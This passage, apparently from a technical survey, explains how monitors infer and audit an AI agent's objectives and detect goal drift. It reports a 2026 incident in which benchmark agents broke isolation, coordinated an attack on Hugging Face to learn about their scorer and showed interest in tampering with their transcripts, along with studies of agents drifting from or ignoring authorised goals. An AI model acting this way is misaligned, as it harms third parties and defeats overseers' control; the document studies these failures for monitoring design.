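Even a perfect record of what an agent does in every situation would be consistent with more than one objective. Ng and Russell showed this in 2000 for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns each state of the world a number that represents how desirable it is.

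Take a world with finitely many states. Let $R$ be the list of their rewards, $P_a$ the table of probabilities that action $a$ leads from one state to another, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, the discount on each later step. Number the actions so that the agent's choice in every state is $a_1$. Its behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0,$$

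where $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the value of each state if the agent carries on as it does, so the condition requires that no other action lead to better states on average.

A reward of zero everywhere makes any observed behaviour optimal, because the agent can't do better by acting differently. If a reward function makes the observed behaviour optimal, so does any positive multiple of it, and so does the sum of any two such functions. Ng and Russell suggested preferring reward functions that have small values and under which departing from the observed behaviour loses the agent a lot of reward. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the observer rather than from the agent's behaviour.

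For the release, an agent that always takes the reviewed path might be trying to get reviewed code into production, or equally to get a responding service with a completed review form on file. These objectives lead to different actions only when the agent finds a way to complete the form without anyone reading the code.

Ng and Russell's condition depends on the agent planning perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption in 2018 and treated behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. The same behaviour then fits a perfect planner rewarded for doing exactly what the agent does, a planner with the opposite reward that always picks the worst option, or a planner with no reward that follows fixed habits.

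A preference for simplicity doesn't exclude these contrived pairs of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that they are at most a fixed amount more complex than the simplest pair that fits. A faithful account of someone's preferences and mistakes would probably be more complex than the contrived pairs, so that preference would count against it.

The release has the same problem on a smaller scale. Unreviewed code is live either because the agent wanted A and planned badly, or because it wanted B and planned well. The formula's $\beta$ is an assumption about how well the agent plans. If the observer keeps $\beta = 1$ for B but allows that an agent aiming at A might be careless enough for $\beta = 0$, the posterior of B on the complete record falls from 0.41 to 0.14, even though the agent's actions are the same. Evidence about the agent's planning has to come from outside the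 record, for example from its error rate on earlier repairs. But counting those earlier outcomes as errors assumes that the agent was then pursuing what it was told to.

An authorisation decision doesn't need much of this precision, however, because it has to separate only authorised objectives from unauthorised ones, and many rival objectives fall on the same side. Suppose the observer splits B's prior equally between "production responds" and "the health check passes", which call for the same plans at the same costs. No observation of the release can distinguish them, and each ends at 0.20 on the complete record. But neither is authorised, and their combined posterior is still 0.41. A monitor should add up the posteriors on each side and need not resolve ties within a side.

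This stops working when one of the tied objectives is authorised and the other isn't, as with A and B. A rule about the action can still stop the harm in that case, since "no routing before a review" can be applied without knowing the agent's motive. But the rule doesn't help predict what the agent will try next or which other systems need protection. Those predictions depend on the motive, even when every candidate is unauthorised.

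### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators faced this problem with real agents. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. To pass, an agent had to use the flaw named in its task to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

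According to The Decoder, OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the motive more loosely, as a search for information needed to complete the evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer, the program that would grade them.

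The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Besides a list of actions, they had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while it reasons. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

To compare motives, METR had AI agents analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each of the 100 agents could receive several labels.

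| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or transcripts of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have both of the first two labels. When only one primary motive could be recorded per agent in the analysis, the recorded motive was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

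The circumstances support the same ranking. The agents already had a way to produce the flag for any task, within four hours according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), Greenblatt's summary of the inquiry he took part in. They held back because they believed, from the paper about the benchmark, that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by a route other than the intended one. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI ran no such check. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs were also impossible to exploit in the intended way. Many agents were confident that theirs was one of them, so they had little reason to expect that there was a legitimate solution to steal.

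The timing fits as well. METR believes that shared projects to get past the scorer made up most of the activity on the message board from the evening of 9 July until the attack, which grew out of one of them. In plan recognition terms, breaking into Hugging Face was a plausible next step for an agent that wanted its flag accepted, but a detour that took much more effort than necessary for an agent that only wanted a flag, since it could already produce one.

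But the same files could serve both motives. A transcript of another agent's run might contain a solution or show how the scorer had judged that run. The agent that became a leading coordinator of the attack reasoned about retrieving earlier agents' logs for its "exact task", which fits a search for answers at least as well. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. Others were working on parts of a larger plan. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, 9 had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator.

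METR acknowledges that the ranking is uncertain. It calls the two leading motives "often ambiguous" and had no time to check the labels in detail. The lead would disappear if the analysis put only 15 of the roughly 60 agents in the wrong group. The model that assigned the labels, GPT-5.6 Sol, also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The record covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, although all those the investigators found were small tests.

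The gaps look too small to reverse the finding, so the finding's main weakness is the labels. There is strong evidence that the agents wanted to know about the scorer, but only moderate evidence that they wanted this most.

Whether the agents wanted the answers or wanted to fool the scorer makes no difference to an authorisation decision. OpenAI describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which is true under either motive. One agent even reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server. The motive does matter for prevention. If the agents wanted answers, protecting the datasets better would remove much of the incentive. If they wanted to fool the scorer, they would probably look for clues elsewhere, so removing the impossible tasks is a more promising start.

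### Evidence that separates the candidates

In 2014, Keren, Gal and Karpas proposed *goal recognition design*, which deals with ambiguity before the agent starts by changing the environment so that different goals require different actions early on. Their measure, *worst-case distinctiveness*, is the largest number of actions an agent can take along an optimal plan before its goal becomes clear. For A and B in the release, it is 1, because an optimal plan for either can include selecting the code.

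Suppose the company changes its tools so that a review counts only if the agent records it before selecting the code. The reviewed path still takes three units, but it now starts with record(review), and the worst-case distinctiveness drops to 0. An agent that selects unreviewed code first has already departed from every optimal plan for A. The posterior of B is then 0.23, up from 0.14 under the old design, and live traffic has not yet moved.

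The company could also make route(production) fail for unreviewed code. A and B would then have exactly the same plans, so an observer could not tell them apart but would no longer need to. This is the better fix when someone has foreseen the shortcut. Goal recognition design is more useful when nobody wants to forbid the shared actions outright, though the 2014 version assumes that agents follow optimal plans, and agents built on language models often don't.

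An observer can also choose where to look, an approach called *active goal recognition*. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an observer who can place one monitor on a map to find out which of two goals a traveller is heading for. The traveller will almost certainly trigger a monitor on the best route to both goals, but this reveals almost nothing about which goal they have. It is more informative to place the monitor on the route to only one goal, because the observer then learns something even if the traveller never triggers it, which is evidence against that goal.

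In the release, a monitor on only select(unreviewed) or only route(production) leaves B at 0.14 when it triggers. If a reliable monitor on record(review) is added to the existing log, B falls to 0.06 when that monitor triggers between the selection and the routing, and rises to 0.41 when the agent routes traffic without triggering it. Looking up the review in the company's code-review system is therefore more useful than a second log of the traffic. Asking the user is another way to gather evidence, but it has its own drawbacks.

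Zhang and colleagues automate the choice with an observer that keeps a joint probability over the agent's location and goal, then simulates possible futures to find the most informative next move. On a grid, updating the two together clearly outperformed passive recognition. The method assumes that the agent doesn't know it is being watched, or at least doesn't react. That assumption would have failed for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. At least 20% of those in METR's dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and even the most informative monitor is of little use if the agent can write to it.

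Another approach is to change the situation and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using a counterfactual test of this kind. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided that other action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob wouldn't start the fire if he could have the money without it, so he intended to collect the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

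To apply the test to the release, an operator could run the agent in a copy of the system where production already responds but runs unreviewed code. An agent pursuing only B should stop, because B is already met, while one pursuing A should still obtain a review or roll back. The agent's behaviour can separate the two objectives, which were tied after select(unreviewed), without exposing any user to the result.

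The test has to account for what the agent believes as well as what it wants. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to kill his uncle and accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be that uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Likewise, an agent that wrongly believed a review was on file could route unreviewed code while intending A. In the copied system, the same false belief might make it stop and look as if it wanted only B. The operator therefore has to make clear to the agent that the review is missing.

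Ward and colleagues give one definition based on the agent's beliefs and another based on behaviour alone. The two are equivalent if the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning roughly that it still chooses the best action after the situation changes, and if it adapts only when it gains by doing so. An agent that wants B but records reviews out of habit would keep recording them in the copied system and look like one that wants A. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, because the test relies on an assumption about planning that behaviour alone can't confirm.

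The test is harder to run when an agent has several motives. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, but who would keep her money if donating brought only one of these benefits. If she were guaranteed the tax deduction alone, she would still donate, so the test would not show that the deduction was a reason. Ward and colleagues therefore refine their definition to guarantee sets of outcomes together, and look for a smallest set that makes the alternative action just as good.

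For the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could give fresh agents the benchmark's solutions, then the scorer's code, then both, and see which of these makes them stop trying to break in. METR could not run this test on the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

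## Keeping track of an objective that changes

A monitor on a long task tracks two objectives, and either can change. The authorised objective changes when the company amends it, for example by asking for a rollback because customers can't wait for a review. The pursued objective changes when the agent replans. *Drift* occurs when the pursued objective departs from the authorised one without approval.

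A monitor can't detect drift from an agent's actions alone. A rollback serves A (production runs reviewed code), but if the company has since insisted on the new version, the same rollback departs from the authorised objective. An agent can also drift by carrying on as before, if it ignores an authorised change. The monitor therefore has to keep separate records of the authorised objective and of its estimate of what the agent is pursuing. Any action can change the estimate, but only a message from someone entitled to amend the authorised objective should change the record of that objective. If the monitor updated the authorised objective from the agent's behaviour, it would end up approving whatever the agent drifted into.

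Some researchers define drift without reference to approval. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as a temporary sub-goal coming to dominate the overall goal, as when an agent keeps searching a topic after it has found what it needs. That wastes effort but may not break any limit. Agents are also supposed to adapt their sub-goals, which makes drift hard to distinguish from acceptable adaptation. Testers still lack a criterion for drift, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). Whether someone approved the change is a clearer test, but the monitor needs a usable record of the authorised objective to apply it.

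### Five ways to store an objective

The simplest record is the user's request, word for word, followed by any later messages. However, this text doesn't show which parts still apply or how much of the task is done. A program also can't check an action against "fix the failed release" unless a person or a language model interprets the words.

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes that comparison numerically as it supervises agents retrying failed tasks. It converts the task's goal, any guidance from earlier attempts and the current action into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. It measures how dissimilar the action is to the goal and guidance, then averages the result over recent steps, with a weight of 0.3 on the newest. The alarm threshold is 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.55 for actions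 that only gather information, and 0.50 for the rest. A second model checks high-risk cases.

For the release, suppose that selecting the code and recording the review each have a dissimilarity of 0.40 to the request, while routing traffic, which sounds more like a repair, has 0.30. After select(unreviewed) and route(production), the average is 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.37. On the reviewed path, the average is 0.40 after the review and 0.37 after the routing, so no threshold separates the two paths at that point. The missing review doesn't change how relevant the routing sounds. The averaged check also runs after the tool call, when the traffic has already moved.

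Live supervision helped in Zhao and colleagues' tests. An agent completed 49 of 83 banking tasks it had initially failed when it had both supervision and guidance, compared with 39 when it had guidance alone. But the supervision also checked for loops and for missed corrections, so the gain is weak evidence that the similarity score itself helped.

A posterior depends on what else the agent could have done. With Bayesian inverse planning and the same costs and priors as before, the probability of B (production merely responds) is 0.55 after the selection and the routing, but 0.06 if the second action is record(review). This calculation assumes that the agent's objective stays the same, so evidence from earlier actions can outweigh evidence of a late change. Suppose the agent first performs ten routine actions, each twice as likely under A as under B, and then routes unreviewed code. Although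 the routing is about 7.4 times as likely under B, the posterior of B is still below 0.001.

To allow for a change, the observer can assume a small probability $\varepsilon$ that the agent switches from A to B before each new action. If $b$ is the current probability of B and the agent then takes action $a$, the update is

$$b'=b+\varepsilon(1-b),\qquad b_{\text{new}}=\frac{b'\,P(a\mid B)}{b'\,P(a\mid B)+(1-b')\,P(a\mid A)}.$$

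With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the late routing now raises B to 0.45. The update gradually discounts old evidence, so it responds faster to a change but produces more false alarms. The observer has to choose $\varepsilon$, like $\beta$ and the priors, with little evidence from the record.

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) specifies when an agent may give up a goal. In their theory, an agent has a *persistent goal* if it wants an outcome that it believes hasn't come about yet. It must keep the goal until it believes that the outcome has come about or never will.

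Cohen and Levesque's theory shaped *belief-desire-intention* agents, which keep separate stores for what they take to be true, what they would like to achieve and the partial plans they have committed to. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) contrasts two strengths of commitment in the theory. A *fanatical* commitment ends only when the goal is achieved or impossible, while a *relativised* one can also end when the reason for the goal no longer holds.

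Relativised commitment suits an agent that works for someone else, because the reason for the commitment can be "the company still wants this". The commitment ends if the company legitimately changes its mind, but not if the agent merely replans. In Zhu and Wang's version of the software release, the agent replaced A with B although production wasn't running reviewed code, a review was still possible and the company hadn't changed its mind. After the shortcut, a store of commitments would still list A as unmet, even if production were responding perfectly.

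The commitment does not forbid the shortcut, though, because the agent could route unreviewed code and still achieve A later by rolling back. The conditions for dropping a goal also depend on the agent's beliefs. An agent that wrongly concludes that no reviewer will ever answer may drop A without breaking the rules, so a program outside the agent should check whether the conditions are met.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes such a program, built around a language model that plays games from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The model can only propose goals and actions. Ordinary code keeps the committed plan in a store, and a goal counts as achieved only if logged events confirm it. On one game, the agent abandoned its plan at every scored step without the store and at none with it. This contrast is less impressive than it looks because, without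 the store, the code still worked out a plan for scoring but never showed it to the model, which could hardly have followed it. The result without the store also rests on only two runs, and no version of the agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs.

Temporal logic can express the order of events as well as the outcome, so it can rule out the shortcut. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, in *Synthesis Foundations for Online LTLf Goal Management*, write goals in a logic with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until", which they evaluate over a finite sequence of states. Let $u$ mean that production runs unreviewed code and $r$ that it runs reviewed code, with neither true at the start. The authorised objective is then

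$$(\neg u)\ \mathcal{U}\ r,$$

which means that production must come to run reviewed code, and must not run unreviewed code before then.

Their system stores a model of the environment, the goals in order of priority, and a strategy that achieves all of them however the environment responds. After each action, it rewrites every formula into what remains to be satisfied. If neither $u$ nor $r$ holds in the new state, the formula above stays essentially the same. If $r$ holds, the formula becomes "true". If only $u$ holds, it becomes "false", and no later action can change that. The formula is still undecided after the selection and the review, but false after the selection and the routing. A gate could rewrite the formula in the same way using the predicted result of route(production), and refuse the action before it runs.

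The rewritten formulas remove the need to keep the full history, and De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the results. But once reviewed code is running, the formula doesn't prohibit running unreviewed code the next day. A company that wants a lasting ban on unreviewed code has to enforce it separately.

When someone adds a goal, the system checks whether the agent can achieve it together with every goal of higher priority, and rejects the new goal if not. Otherwise it goes through the lower-priority goals in order and drops any that the agent can no longer achieve alongside the goals already kept. Suppose the company adds that the new version must be live within two actions, which only the shortcut achieves. The system rejects this deadline if it ranks below the review requirement. If the deadline ranks higher, the system drops the review requirement, so a limit that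 must never be dropped has to rank first.

The worst-case computing time for these checks grows doubly exponentially with the size of the goals. The system also assumes a correct model and a full view of the environment's state, which a monitor with an incomplete log doesn't have.

| Representation | What it stores | What updates it | What is lost | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
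| Request as text | The user's words | New messages | Nothing, but old and current wishes look alike | Only with a person or model to interpret it |
| Similarity score | A running average | Each action | Alternatives, and gradually older actions | Yes, but only for apparent relevance |
| Posterior | A probability for each candidate | Each action | The individual actions | Yes, against a threshold someone has to choose |
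| Commitments | Goals and the conditions for dropping them | Success, impossibility or withdrawal | Dropped goals, unless logged | Yes, if outside code tests the conditions |
| Temporal-logic goals | Formulas, priorities and a strategy | Each action, and each goal added or dropped | Satisfied goals and the history | Yes, with a correct model and full observation |

For the release, they would contain the following after two actions.

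| Representation | After select, record | After select, route |
|---|---|---|
| Request as text | "fix the failed release" | "fix the failed release" |
| Similarity score (average dissimilarity) | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Posterior of B, fixed objective | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Posterior of B, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Commitments | A, unmet | A, unmet |
| Temporal-logic goal | $(\neg u)\ \mathcal{U}\ r$ | false |

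Only the posterior estimates what the agent is pursuing. Commitments and formulas are better for storing the authorised objective, as are more detailed records such as goal graphs with authorised edits or structured intent profiles. A monitor that has to detect drift needs both an estimate of the objective the agent is pursuing and a record of the authorised one.

### When the user changes the objective

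Even without drift, it can be hard to work out the current authorised objective from a conversation in which the user keeps revising it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested language models on this with a benchmark called IntentFlux. It treats a request as a set of small goals that the user can edit in three ways:

- *add* introduces a goal, such as "tell the support team before routing traffic";
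- *delete* withdraws one, such as the message to the support team;
- *replace* exchanges one for another, such as "deploy version 12" for "deploy version 13".

In the benchmark, a simulated user mentions values it later replaces and constraints it later withdraws. A withdrawn constraint is included only if obeying it would change the grade. After the last edit, the user asks for the answer without restating the request.

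Eight models each attempted 125 tasks. They completely solved between 58% and 64% of the tasks when they received the final request in one message, compared with between 18% and 26% in the dialogues with the most changes.

Those dialogues were also longer, so Zhang, Cao and colleagues added a turn-matched control. The user gave the final request in the first turn, then spent the same number of turns confirming that nothing had changed. One model, Qwen3.5-122B, had an average score of 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 when the request changed. Most of the loss therefore came from the changes, not the length, but this varied by type of task. (The losses in the table predate rounding.)

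| Type of task (number of tasks) | Single message | Same length, no changes | With changes | Loss against the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, HumanEval (10) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Programming, LiveCodeBench (10) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Database queries (21) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Tool calls (21) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Describing tables in words (24) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
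| Summaries (18) | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Mathematics (21) | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

In mathematics, the control did as badly as the changing dialogue because the model tended to commit to an answer too early. The task sets are small, so a loss of 0.40 on LiveCodeBench is only four tasks. A larger test used 627 tasks and a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. As the number of changes grew, LiveCodeBench scores fell from 0.582 to 0.273, but tool-call scores rose slightly, from 0.657 to 0.705.

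Agents made errors other than obeying withdrawn requests. When the user deleted a goal, agents often left it out of the final answer but still failed the task. After a replacement, a common error in tool calls was putting the new value in the wrong argument. Conclusions the agent drew from an old request can also persist after the request changes. For example, an agent that chose a server because it suited version 12 may keep that server after the switch to version 13.

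The paper's remedy, StateForge, uses a language model to update a list of current goals after each message and remove conclusions that depended on deleted goals. In a separate comparison on the 125 tasks, it raised Qwen3.5-122B's average score from 0.367 to 0.467, while two existing tools that compress the conversation gave scores of 0.354 and 0.392. Supplying the exact final goals raised the score to 0.549, still far below the 0.778 for a single message. An agent with a perfect record of the authorised objective may therefore still act on it incorrectly while the old messages remain in its context.

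The list itself may not be what helps, because in a rerun a plain recap with the same computing budget scored 0.441, against 0.428 for StateForge, a difference well within chance. In another test, the agent used tools in simulated services such as food delivery. Its average score was 0.697 when the user's request stayed the same and 0.594 when it changed, but 0.720 when the user restated the final request at the end. Restating the current objective before an important action is therefore a precaution that takes little effort, although the evidence comes from one model, and the share of tasks it solved completely did not change.

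Zhang, Cao and colleagues call these failures "intent drift", but in many of them the agent misunderstands what the user now wants rather than adopting another objective. The benchmark also treats every user message as a valid change, so it does not settle who may change the objective.

### When the agent drifts on its own

Agents also drift without an attacker. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund whose overall goal was to reduce carbon emissions. The researchers instructed them to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions. In this version of the experiment, the agents received no messages urging them to keep pursuing profit.

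The experimenters compared each run with one in which the agent pursued low emissions from the start. They measured drift through action as the fall in the share of the budget invested in low-emission stocks, so a fall from 80% to 60% counted as 0.2. They measured drift through inaction as the extra share of high-emission stocks that the agent still held at the end, despite instructions to sell them.

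GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift through action, even after 64 steps. Across the four models tested, drift through inaction was larger than drift through action. A monitor that updates its estimate only when the agent acts can miss drift through inaction, because every new purchase may serve the authorised objective while the agent never makes the required sales. Storing the commitment to sell the old stocks would let the monitor see that it was still open.

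Conversation length was probably not the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, drift fell sharply for most models. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with noise, drift grew with the number of noisy replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. However, most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, and both tests included messages that argued for profit.

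Results from Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, also cast doubt on length as the cause. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the model's context was.

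Agents can also stop following instructions within a few steps. Zhao and colleagues gave agents specific corrections before they retried a failed task, then recorded when each of 173 runs first violated one. Almost all runs (99%) complied at first, but only 71% had no violation by step 5, and fewer than half had none by step 13. A run that violated a correction once stayed in the count even if the agent later complied, so the figures don't measure how many agents were violating corrections at any given step.

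Evidence from coding agents is weaker. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming tasks in a row and a standing rule to follow. When the rule was to write passwords directly into the code, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it more often as the session went on, even without comments in the code opposing it. But a second model used to check for deliberate violations did not confirm them, so the agents may simply have failed to follow the rule. With opposing comments in the code, GPT-5 mini broke a different rule, which put speed ahead of security checks, in every run by the ninth task. A monitor would count this as drift even though the agent was moving towards safer code.

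An agent can also inherit drift from another agent's record. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues returned to the investment fund with newer models. Their drift score at each step equals the share of money in the wrong stocks when the fund is fully invested. With profit as the authorised goal, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps, despite messages pressing them to favour the environment. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the authorised goal.

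Those runs still included the messages. Menon and colleagues describe no such pressure in another version, where GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps and continued for ten more after it should have switched to profit. A newer model then took over for ten steps. Of the models tested in this role, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift in that time. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the stocks they had inherited. The effect depends heavily on the task, since most models recovered fully in a simulated emergency room where agents ranked patients. None of the tested models is newer than 2025, and later ones may be more resistant.

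Another experiment tested whether agents would accept an authorised change. After 15 steps, the experimenters rewrote the original instructions, changing the goal from profit to low emissions, without announcing the change in the conversation. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued to pursue profit, whereas the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. The agents that kept pursuing profit had drifted under the definition used here, although their behaviour had not changed.

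If a second agent takes over the release after the shortcut, it inherits a record with no review. The first agent's summary might even describe the repair as complete because production is responding. The company should therefore give the second agent the authorised objective from a store that neither agent can edit, and the monitor should compare the second agent's actions with that objective instead of the first agent's summary.

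## Testing whether actions served the authorised purpose

An auditor who already knows the authorised objective can ask whether an agent pursuing it would have acted this way. This is a narrower question than how to rank candidate objectives, which requires an observer to choose priors and guess what else the agent might have wanted. Privacy researchers have worked on the narrower question for more than a decade, because privacy rules often limit the purposes for which someone may use personal data. An American hospital, for example, may use medical records for treatment and billing but not for gossip.

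*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of rule. An *only-for* rule limits an action to listed purposes, as with the medical records. A *not-for* rule forbids a particular purpose, as when Yahoo promised not to use the content of emails for marketing. Enforcing either kind requires a way to tell whether an action was for a given purpose. In earlier methods, someone had to use intuition to label actions with their purposes before the software could compare the labels.

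### Actions as parts of a plan

Tschantz and colleagues' main example is a hospital physician who takes an X-ray and then sends the patient's record to a private practice for further analysis. The physician owns the practice and profits from the referral. The hospital allows such referrals only for treatment, so its auditor has to find out whether this one was for treatment.

Tschantz and colleagues count an action as being for a purpose if the agent chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. They require the action to be *non-redundant*, but not necessary. An action is redundant if the agent's other actions, left unchanged, would achieve the purpose just as well without it. Requiring necessity would be too strict because, if either of two specialists could make a diagnosis, neither referral is necessary, and a physician who consulted one of them would fail the test.

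The same distinction matters for the failed release. Recording a review isn't necessary for A (production runs reviewed code), because the agent could roll back instead. It is still not redundant when the agent takes the reviewed path, because without it the same sequence of actions would send users to unreviewed code.

To find the best plans, the auditor models the environment as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of states, actions, the probability $t(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards worth less. The reward measures how well an action in a given state serves the purpose, so each purpose has its own reward function. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected total reward an agent can obtain from state $s$. The value of taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards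 is

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}t(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s').$$

An action is optimal if its $Q^*$ equals $V^*$.

In the hospital, the X-ray has a 90% chance of being clear enough for the physician to make a diagnosis at once. Otherwise only the private practice can help, and its analysis succeeds in 80% of cases. A diagnosis earns a reward of 12 and everything else earns 0. Tschantz and colleagues leave $\gamma$ open, so we set it to 0.9.

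If the X-ray is clear, an immediate diagnosis is worth 12. Sending the record first delays the diagnosis by a step and lowers its value to 10.8, so no optimal plan for treatment includes the referral. If the X-ray is unclear, there is no diagnosis without the referral, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 after accounting for the delay and the 80% chance of a diagnosis. The referral is then for treatment, even in the one case in five where the practice finds nothing, because an action can be for a purpose it fails to achieve.

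An optimal plan can still include actions that don't serve the purpose. Once the physician has made the diagnosis, sending the record neither earns nor delays any reward, so it is as good as stopping. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add a "stop" action and exclude any optimal plan that takes extra actions for the same reward.

### What an auditor can conclude

The auditor compares the action sequences that could have produced the log with those that an optimal, non-redundant plan for treatment could produce. If no sequence appears in both sets, the auditor reports a violation of the only-for rule, as with the clear X-ray.

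If the sets overlap, the audit is inconclusive. A physician who wanted only the fee would also have referred the patient with the unclear X-ray, and Tschantz and colleagues say such a physician has "tenable deniability". They consider it practically impossible to prove that someone obeyed an only-for rule, although an agent that passes the audit at least behaves as if it obeyed.

They also claim that the physician's whole strategy, covering both kinds of X-ray, would be optimal for profit. That doesn't follow from the fees they assume, because a physician seeking profit would also refer patients with clear X-rays. A long series of records without any such referral would therefore be evidence that the physician wasn't seeking profit, even though no single record could be.

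The conclusions are reversed for a not-for rule. If no optimal plan for profit could have produced the log, the physician obeyed the rule against profit. If one could have, the auditor can conclude little. Tschantz and colleagues advise investigating only logs that fit the forbidden purpose and don't fit an allowed one.

*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012), a revised version of this work, reduces the comparison to a check on each action in a complete log. The auditor rejects the log if any action is suboptimal ($Q^*(s,a)<V^*(s)$) or if any action other than stopping is redundant ($Q^*(s,a)\le 0$).

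To audit the failed release, we turn each unit of cost into one step of delay, so a rollback takes three steps. The step that achieves the objective earns 10, every other step earns 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. For A, the reviewed path and the rollback are each worth 8.1 at the start. After select(unreviewed), recording the review is worth 9, but routing traffic is worth only 7.29 because the agent would then need three more steps to get reviewed code into production. An agent planning for A would therefore not route traffic yet. For B (production merely responds), routing at that point is worth 10.

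| Record | Fits a best plan for A | Fits a best plan for B |
|---|---|---|
| select | yes | yes |
| select, record, route | yes | no |
| rollback | yes | no |
| select, route | no | yes |
| select, record, export, route | no | no |
| select, record, route, export | no | no |

The last two rows include export(customers), which copies customer data out of the system. When the agent exported data between the review and the routing, the earlier ranking of candidates still gave A alone a probability of 0.90. The auditor rejects the same record because the export delays A by a step, even if data theft was never listed as a candidate. An export after the routing doesn't delay A, so only the ban on redundant actions excludes it.

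These verdicts are more definite than the posteriors because the audit does not allow for mistakes by the agent. It corresponds to Bayesian inverse planning with an infinite $\beta$, applied to one purpose at a time and without priors. The audit needs no information about what happens after an action, so a gate could in principle apply it to route(production) before the traffic moves.

The audit is less useful when the log has gaps. If the log shows "select, route" but may have lost a review, the auditor can't report a violation, because the review may have taken place. This holds even if the log loses only one review in ten, a rate that a probabilistic estimate can take into account.

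### What people mean by a purpose

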